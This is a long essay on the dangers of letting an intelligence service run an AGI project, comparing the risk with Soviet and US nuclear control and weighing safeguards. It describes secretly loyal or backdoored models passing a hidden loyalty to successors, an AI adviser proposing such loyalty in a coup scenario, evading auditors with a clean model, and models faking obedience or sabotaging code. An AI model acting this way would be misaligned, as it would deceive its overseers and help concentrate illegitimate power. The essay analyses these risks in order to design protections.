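One way to replace people who could refuse orders is with AI systems that have singular loyalty, meaning they openly obey one leader before the law or the institution. A government could end up with such systems without ever deciding on principle to build them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal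 orders.

An intelligence service that ran the AI project would be well placed to replace its own analysts with AI systems that obeyed its chief. Secrecy would protect it from the public scrutiny that Forethought expects to push other agencies towards AI that follows the law. The service would be less well placed to replace troops with robots. Beria's ministry had divisions of troops, but the NSA has none, and a head of state or a general would have a better claim to command an army's robots.

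An AI system with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The head of an AI project could first replace the staff with obedient AI, then order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors until some of them were running military equipment. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to find, and thought that hiding it in a prominent model would take so much technical work that people would notice. Both obstacles shrink as AI does more of the research.

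An intelligence service in command of the project would probably be better placed than anyone else to secretly rig the AGI to obey it. It would control the training, and it could cite national security as a reason to deny outside auditors the data and code they needed. Governments also rely on intelligence agencies to check other people's technology, as the United States now relies on the NSA to assess frontier models, so the service might end up inspecting its own work. Intelligence agencies have secretly rigged technology before. For more than twenty years from 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world.

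A few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to find flaws in the military's systems, design weapons in secret or plan a takeover that looked legal at every step, even if the army had not yet adopted AI. They could also hide how capable their AI was. Forethought expects access to narrow because rising costs leave fewer projects and automated research leaves fewer people in each project who need to use the best model.

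A chief executive who kept his company's best model to himself would have to explain this to his staff. An intelligence service would restrict access in the same way by following its normal rules, which limit secrets to people who need to know them. Even a lead of many months over outsiders would last much longer than most coups take.

The three routes can also reinforce each other. Forethought imagines a US government project in 2030 that puts all frontier AI development under Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. When he begins to worry about what the Pentagon will do with his work, his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty. The systems end up in drones, tanks and communication networks, and one day robots surround the White House on his orders.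 A spy chief in his position would start with more secrecy and more practice at deception, but also with colleagues trained to be suspicious.

That story requires so many things to go wrong that its details are not a reliable forecast. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempted military coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought also expects armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons.

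But a coup does not need a whole army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement tends to come true. Davidson thinks 10% of an automated force could be enough if it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In the ten-unit example, one disloyal machine could help a coup more than one disobedient unit could hinder it.

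### Would AGI make dictators less secure?

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states control people by threatening them and inspiring loyalty, and that neither works on autonomous AI. An AI agent could undermine the regime, but the police could not jail it or frighten it into confessing. It could fake loyalty to the party, copy itself or move abroad. AI would also leave the regime with more unemployed people who had reason to be angry.

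Part of this argument is wrong about why rulers need loyalty. A ruler worries about a guard's loyalty because the guard has ambitions and relatives and can be bribed. If a machine reliably did what its controller wanted, its lack of loyalty would not matter. The controller could not punish it, but Stalin could not punish a bomb either, and that never made the bomb a threat to him.

Veitch's argument is much stronger if the machines are unreliable, and they might be, since frontier models have sabotaged code in experiments. A ruler might discover the problem only after such models were running his police, when threats would be useless. Forethought accepts that someone could seize power using AI that only appeared obedient and later lose that power to the AI, but this would not give the dictator's subjects their freedom back.

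A ruler's own AI systems could also mislead him by accident. Officials already mislead dictators, as when they reported imaginary harvests to Mao. AGI could help by checking such reports against satellite pictures and railway records. But if every ministry used a copy of the same model, they could all make the same mistake, and the ruler would take their agreement as confirmation. Someone who secretly controlled the model could also use it to deceive him. AGI may therefore expose many of the small lies local officials tell, while making the ruler more vulnerable to a larger deception by whoever controls the model. A ruler who was misled about his country could still do a lot of harm before his mistakes brought him down.

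That gives the ruler reason to fear the intelligence service. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) argue in *Preventive Repression* that authoritarian leaders stay in power mainly by stopping opponents from organising, and that the specialised agencies that do this can use their position to gain influence at the ruler's expense. AGI would strengthen an agency's position further. The agency could know what the ruler's ministers, generals and family were saying, and he would depend on it to warn him of plots.

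The ruler could try the old remedy of setting up a rival agency, with its own AGI. This would divide the country's chips and data, so each agency's AI would probably be worse than a single agency's. He could instead control the AGI himself, but he would still need engineers to tell him whether the controls worked. Khrushchev could remove Beria because the army had its own officers and did not answer to the secret police. If the army and the secret police had both run on AI from Beria's ministry, Khrushchev might have had no force to use against him.

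A prudent dictator might therefore refuse to let his spies run an AGI project. This may be the obstacle most likely to influence him. But he would probably put the project under someone he trusted more instead, or divide control among people who distrusted each other. Neither arrangement would restore the public's protection if the machines still obeyed orders that human police would refuse.

### Training machines to refuse

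Machines could also refuse orders. Developers already train models to turn down harmful requests, and Forethought wants them to train models not to help with coups. A trained refusal could in some ways be more dependable than a soldier's. If the training worked, every copy of the model would refuse, and nobody could sway it, as they might a soldier, with threats to family or the offer of a promotion.

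The first difficulty is deciding which orders a model should refuse. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer 2025) describes the legal confusion when a senior US commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate the public's liberties. If the law is unclear about what a general should do, engineers will find it hard to write a rule for a model. The model may also have less information about the situation than the general.

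A plotter could also break a coup into harmless-looking tasks. One copy of the model might draw up a duty roster while another looked for flaws in a communications network, as it would if the aim were to fix them. A single conversation may give the model no reason to refuse, so Forethought recommends that developers keep records and review patterns of use over time.

Even a well-designed refusal depends on who controls the training. An intelligence service running the project would have the model's weights and the retraining staff that the Pentagon lacked in its dispute with Anthropic. It might remove the refusals without sinister motives, because it shared Defense Secretary Hegseth's fear of a model that shuts down mid-operation. A soldier's conscience is harder to retrain, so a state whose soldier refuses an order has to find another, who may also refuse.

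Some people doubt that states can do without human beings to this extent. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that computers have no stake in what happens, that judgement about goals and values will remain a human job, and that automated warfare will depend on people even more than before. He also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, which is hard to reconcile with what AI did in 2026, but his point about people does not depend on that forecast. A machine police force would still need electricity, spare parts and someone to decide its purpose.

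Some of the technicians who keep the data centres running could refuse to cooperate, as AI researchers can today. But a ruler needs far fewer technicians than soldiers, so he could pay them better and watch them more closely. Technicians also rarely see the people the police arrest, so they may have less cause to refuse than the men who faced the crowd in Leipzig.

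## Whether coercive control is more dangerous with AGI than with bombs

Beria's control of the Soviet bomb project was terrible for the prisoners who worked on it, but it probably did little to make the finished bomb more dangerous to Soviet citizens. The argument that an intelligence service in control of AGI would be more dangerous has four premises:

1. AGI adds to the apparatus's own powers, because it can do much of a secret police's daily work.
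2. It works inside the country, against individuals, where a ruler has no sensible use for a nuclear bomb.
3. It weakens the human checks on abuse, because machines can replace people who might refuse, delay or leak.
4. The resulting rule could last, because AGI could remove some of the causes that have ended other dictatorships.

The first premise has the best support, since models can already read messages in bulk and identify anonymous writers. But the premise holds for any intelligence service that can get a good model, whether or not the service runs the project that made it.

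The second claim is almost as secure. Nuclear weapons help a ruler at home mainly by deterring foreign powers from invading to remove him. Perhaps the closest thing to a nuclear coup happened in April 1961, when French generals seized Algiers while France had a nuclear device at a test site in the Sahara. The government exploded the device on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing. Historians disagree about whether it hurried the test to keep the device from the generals, but it is hard to see how they could have used it to govern Paris.

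How far the third premise holds depends on how much of the police and army a state automates, and no state has yet automated enough to test the premise.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Dictators have usually fallen because they died, lost a war or lost the support of the people around them. Forethought points out that a ruler who took power with AGI could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI, and could set AI to pursue his goals long into the future. This would protect the regime from disloyal allies and perhaps from the ruler's death, but it could still lose a war unless the country was far ahead of all the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers both the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, if AI progress speeds up enough, and the possibility that competitors soon catch up. The short leads between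 AI developers so far make the second plausible. But the argument doesn't require a dictatorship that lasts forever, because a police state that outlived its founder by two or three generations would be bad enough.

### Nuclear war and the danger that police control adds

One objection is that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and no surveillance state has killed a comparable number through surveillance. The Soviet secret police recorded shooting about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, its two worst years. A large nuclear war could kill more than that within an hour, and many more would starve afterwards.

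The two dangers differ in what can be reversed. The survivors of a nuclear war could not bring back the dead, but they could in time rebuild their country and choose its government. Most people in a police state stay alive but can't change who rules them. East Germans regained that power after forty years because their rulers' own forces would not fight for the regime, and AGI might let rulers replace forces who could refuse.

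AGI is also much more likely to be abused. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because retaliation might kill the leaders who ordered the attack. Citizens under surveillance cannot retaliate like that. Unlike nuclear war, surveillance can also be extended gradually, with a plausible reason for each step. Some states already use AI against their critics.

This comparison leaves open which technology is more dangerous overall, and bombs may well be. But the argument is about who should control each technology, which depends on how much danger the apparatus's control adds:

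Added danger = (chance of abuse under the apparatus − chance of abuse under someone else) × harm from the abuse

For bombs, the harm is enormous, but the difference in brackets seems to have been close to zero. The party leadership decided whether the Soviet Union would use its bombs, both before and after Beria's arrest. The danger in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came from the choices of Khrushchev, Kennedy and their commanders, and it made no obvious difference that a police chief had run the original Soviet project. For AGI, the difference is probably large, because the apparatus would abuse it by doing its usual work with fewer limits.

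The objection still has some force. A nuclear war would do so much harm that even a tiny increase in its probability would matter, and nobody can prove that Beria's role had no such effect. But an intelligence-run AGI effort could also make nuclear war more likely, because a rival that expected the project to leave it helpless might attack first. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, report that everyone they consulted agreed that such a project would use too much electricity for the United States to hide it in a single region. They expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project.

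### What running the project adds to buying its product

An intelligence service can also get AI without running an AGI project, by buying a model, downloading one or pressuring a company into cooperating. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes how much control the US government has over arms manufacturers it does not own. The government is their main buyer, decides which of their staff get security clearances, stations its own employees in their factories, and can block foreign investors. It could treat an AI company the same way.

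For mass surveillance, this objection is largely correct. A police ministry can sort a country's messages with a model that anyone can download. Running the project adds four other things:

| | A service that buys or commandeers a model | A service that runs the project |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually has the same models as other customers, or slightly better ones | Can keep the best model for itself |
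| Obedience | Gets a model that the company trained to follow the company's rules | Chooses whose orders the model follows, and which orders come first |
| Refusals | Needs the company's help, or the weights and skilled staff, to remove them | Can leave them out from the start |
| Secrecy | Has to deal with company staff who know what it asked for | Can classify the training, the tests and even the model's existence |

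These additions matter most for the third and fourth premises. An intelligence service that bought its model could read everyone's messages, but would find it much harder to build a secret loyalty into the machines an army uses. Other customers might notice odd behaviour in a model they shared with the service, and rival companies would have models good enough to look for it. Secrecy makes the other three additions more dangerous, because outsiders cannot object to a change they don't know about.

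A service that buys from a company rather than running the project itself could still get most of what is in the right-hand column if the company's executives gave it a special model and told hardly anyone. Bostrom prefers an arrangement in which the company and the government can each block the other, which he calls "a kind of dual veto". He thinks this is safer than a nationalised project run by the security state, but the veto protects the public only if the company is willing to use it.

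### Company leaders who could abuse AGI

Company leaders might themselves be the danger. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Harris and Harris, who favour a secured national project, are just as worried about the companies. Some researchers they interviewed distrusted their own industry's leaders, and one expected that automated research could eventually leave a single executive in control of a company's most advanced work.

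An executive would be at least as well placed as a spy chief to secretly rig a model to serve himself. But he would start without prisons, informers, wiretaps or the legal power to keep secrets, and the police could arrest him if they found out. A spy chief would already have many of these powers, and the agency responsible for catching him might be his own. An executive could therefore start such a plot more easily than he could complete it, at least until AI could supply the force he lacked.

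The danger from executives is a good reason to watch AI companies closely, and perhaps a reason for public ownership, but a poor reason to make a spy agency the owner. Even public ownership is contested. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every revolution in information technology brings similar calls for central control in the name of safety or security. He is right that such calls are common, but earlier technologies could not do the work of a police force.

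### The case for a secured national project

The best argument for involving intelligence services is that they may be better than companies at stopping spies. Harris and Harris, who run the security firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and staff at the leading AI companies. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. Insiders had earlier told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher said there was a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work.

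They also found weaknesses that better passwords would not fix. American data centres use many Chinese-made components, which a spy could have tampered with. Intelligence specialists told them that dividing a training cluster among several states would leave the links between the sites too vulnerable. Because a secure data centre takes years to build, they wanted the country to start before knowing whether it would need one.

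Many of these claims come from anonymous sources, and Harris and Harris redacted parts of their report, so outsiders cannot check how often theft happened. The general point is still convincing. A company with a thousand well-paid researchers and a deadline is a fairly easy target for a foreign intelligence service, and people who have carried out such attacks know best how to stop them.

An intelligence agency could protect an AGI project from theft without running it. The NSA could set security standards for AI companies, test their defences and warn them about spies, while other people decided what to train and who could use it. But an agency that vets the staff and monitors the network can still remove people it dislikes and read what is on the network.

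Harris and Harris acknowledge that if their proposed project succeeded, a few people would control the AGI and could use it to reshape the world directly, which nobody can do with a bomb. They imagine a political appointee on a four-year term with more power than any leader in history. Security makes this worse, because preventing leaks means letting fewer people know the secrets. Harris and Harris suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, as in the nuclear chain of command. They also want the overseers to talk directly to researchers, and a rule that nobody may consult a highly persuasive model alone.

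Those who make the nuclear comparison acknowledge a weakness in it. Designers can build locks around a missile officer's two choices, where to aim and whether to launch, but a person using AGI can ask it for anything.

### How well courts and legislatures check intelligence services

American intelligence services answer to courts and Congress, whereas Beria's answered to no comparable body. Congress controls the American agencies' money, judges can declare their programmes illegal, and voters can remove the president who directs them. These checks make an American project considerably safer than a Soviet one would have been.

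Checks on secret government programs have often worked slowly. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman knew nothing about it until Roosevelt died. From 1945 to 1975, the NSA and its predecessors received copies of international telegrams from three American companies. A Senate investigation exposed this, and in 1978 Congress set up a special court to approve national security wiretaps. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's collection of phone records in 2013, but an appeals court didn't rule it illegal, and Congress didn't end it, until 2015.

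Intelligence services can also interfere with their overseers. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that CIA officers had improperly accessed computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's torture of prisoners.

In the telegram and phone cases, the abuse ended only after Congress or the courts had learned of it. Investigators depended on documents and people willing to talk. AGI would produce records too, and a well-designed system might keep better ones than clerks. But if the service controlled those records and had replaced most of its clerks, investigators would have fewer people to question. A delay in discovering abuse would also matter more, because a service could do far more with AGI in thirty years, or even two, than it could with telegrams.

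### One Western project or several

The US government might merge the country's AI developers for reasons unrelated to intelligence agencies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how one project and several would affect racing, security and power. It concludes that the overall effect of having a single project is very unclear, but that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

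A single project would end most of the racing between American companies, and racing can tempt them to neglect safety. But regulation could also slow that race, and competitors have some reasons to be safer, such as customers who prefer reliable products. The effect on China is harder to predict. If pooling the chips gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down at a dangerous moment without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. American leaders would also find it politically harder to pause after justifying the project as a way to beat China.

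The effect on theft is unclear for similar reasons. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder than it would attack any of several companies. Forethought thinks the government could probably secure several projects, though its researchers say they are not experts in this.

A single project's effect on power is clearer. Rival developers have the skill and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and competition pushes each of them to sell its best models, since a company that stopped might not survive. A single project would face neither pressure. It could still let companies adapt and sell its models, but officials could change that policy.

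The answer depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from this at under 10%, and they accept that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. In an online forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a more pessimistic critic compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are safe AIs and others are dangerous. More projects draw more balls. The critic thinks attacking humanity is easier than defending it, so a single dangerous AI could be enough to cause disaster, and a safe one that arrived three months earlier would not help much.

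One of the note's authors replied that one good project might save the rest. Suppose each project has a two-in-five chance of learning how to make AGI safe. With only one project, there is a three-in-five chance that nobody learns how. If there are five projects and two succeed, those two can share the method or help prove that the other three systems are dangerous. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and had seen little sign that they were racing to be the safest.

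They disagree mainly about whether a safe AI can protect people from a dangerous one. The author thought it could for the next few years, but might fail to once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If the critic is right, that is a serious argument for having very few projects and running them cautiously.

The argument gives much less support to an intelligence-run project. The critic wanted someone to inspect each ball and stop drawing until they were confident about the next one, but intelligence officials have a strong professional reason to fear that a rival will get there first. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown to leave more time for testing, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rejected it, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" (Riley, 2026,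 *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). A secretive service would also be less likely than a company to share a safety method with foreigners, or even to admit that it had one.

### Civilian ownership and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

If the main danger is that the same people would build AGI and use it for coercion, the natural remedy is to give those jobs to different people. The United States did this with the bomb. An early bill would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy in peacetime, and many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. Truman instead signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. At the start of 1947, the army handed over its bomb plants and laboratories to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission.

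The commission kept the finished bombs too. When the armed forces asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

The separation weakened under pressure. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the air force hold some complete weapons, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. The principle of civilian control remained in place, but presidents decided case by case that the military needed its weapons close at hand. Officials would probably make the same argument about AGI in a crisis.

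Civilian ownership did not end secrecy or police influence either. In December 1949 the commission's Hanford plant released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants. The Act also required the FBI to investigate people who needed access to atomic secrets. In 1954 the commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers and told the commission's chairman what it heard. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

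The Act's model would be harder to apply to AGI. An air force could not detonate a bomb without its plutonium core, so custody of the cores gave civilians real control. If a civilian agency gave an intelligence service a copy of AGI's weights, it would permanently lose control of that copy. To keep control, the agency would have to hold the weights on its own machines and let the service send requests, which it could record and refuse. Trump's June memorandum favors the opposite approach, seeking to ensure that no supplier can switch off a system the security agencies depend on.

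Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that secret, centralised and militarised development would put power in a few hands and destroy public trust. They prefer an openly civilian programme like Apollo, which produced technology for both civilian and military use. But the United States also ran a secret space programme alongside Apollo. In 1961, the year Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon, the government founded the National Reconnaissance Office to run its spy satellites, and it did not admit the agency existed until 1992. A civilian AGI project could likewise coexist with a secret one.

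### Boards, inspectors and the right to stop a training run

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the most detailed design for a government project. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each large training run and each important internal use of a new model. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. The board's membership could follow the model of the five-member board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants, on which no more than three members may belong to the same party.

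Before each major step, researchers would have to show the board evidence that the model was safe enough, and the board would need more than a simple majority to approve going ahead. Any technical employee who feared immediate danger could halt a training run, much as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Staff could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, and a special inspector general with expertise in AI would check whether the project followed its own rules.

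These protections are good against a reckless project but much weaker against an abusive one, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves concentrated power outside the report's scope. The board could stop the service from training a model that might escape, but it would have no clear authority to stop it from using a technically safe model to monitor journalists.

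Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for getting urgent warnings to the president quickly could even strengthen an intelligence service. It is modeled on an alert system that cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The NSA has run that system, so it might run the new one too. If it also led the AGI project, employees would be reporting their bosses through a channel those bosses controlled.

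Forethought suggests instead that a single project do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests. The project would then have to give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and those companies would adapt the models and sell access to the public. The project would have little to do with how people used AGI, and an intelligence service could be one customer among many.

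### Which remedies would survive a determined intelligence service

A remedy is weak if it relies on the service itself to keep it working. Published rules about whom a model obeys are useful because an engineer or a judge can cite them. But the service could publish one set of rules and train the model on another, and outsiders would not know without access to the model.

An inspector general can demand documents and protect whistleblowers, but the president can usually dismiss one. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight who sued.

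Outside audits would be more effective if the auditors could examine the weights, the training data and the code, as Forethought recommends. The service could still show them a clean model and use a different one. To prevent this, auditors could compute a digital fingerprint of the model file they tested and compare it with the fingerprints of the files on the service's working machines, since even a small change to the weights would change the fingerprint. They would need the right to visit those machines without warning, and they could not inspect machines they did not know about. They might also miss a well-hidden loyalty even after examining a model properly.

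Giving Congress and the courts copies of a strong model on their own computers would be a more durable safeguard, because the service could not switch them off. Their staff could use the model to search classified records for signs of abuse, or to check what the service told them. The copies would fall behind as the service trained new models, so the law would have to guarantee regular replacements, and Congress would at least notice if these stopped arriving.

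The most durable protections would be several independent developers and civilian custody of the largest computing clusters. A spy agency could evade an auditor, but it could not shut down rival companies or seize another department's data centres by itself. The electricity use that Harris and Harris describe would probably reveal any frontier cluster it tried to build in secret. Congress could also require the armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier, as Forethought proposes, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI would not affect every machine.

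None of these would be certain to stop a service that had the president's full support and a Congress unwilling to object, but they would force it to persuade or defeat other institutions in public, which takes time and gives people a chance to resist. They would have to be in place before the service had AGI, because afterwards it could use AGI to find ways round them. In China the party could create the same institutions and abolish them whenever it wanted, so the main protection there would be the leader's fear of giving his spies too much power.
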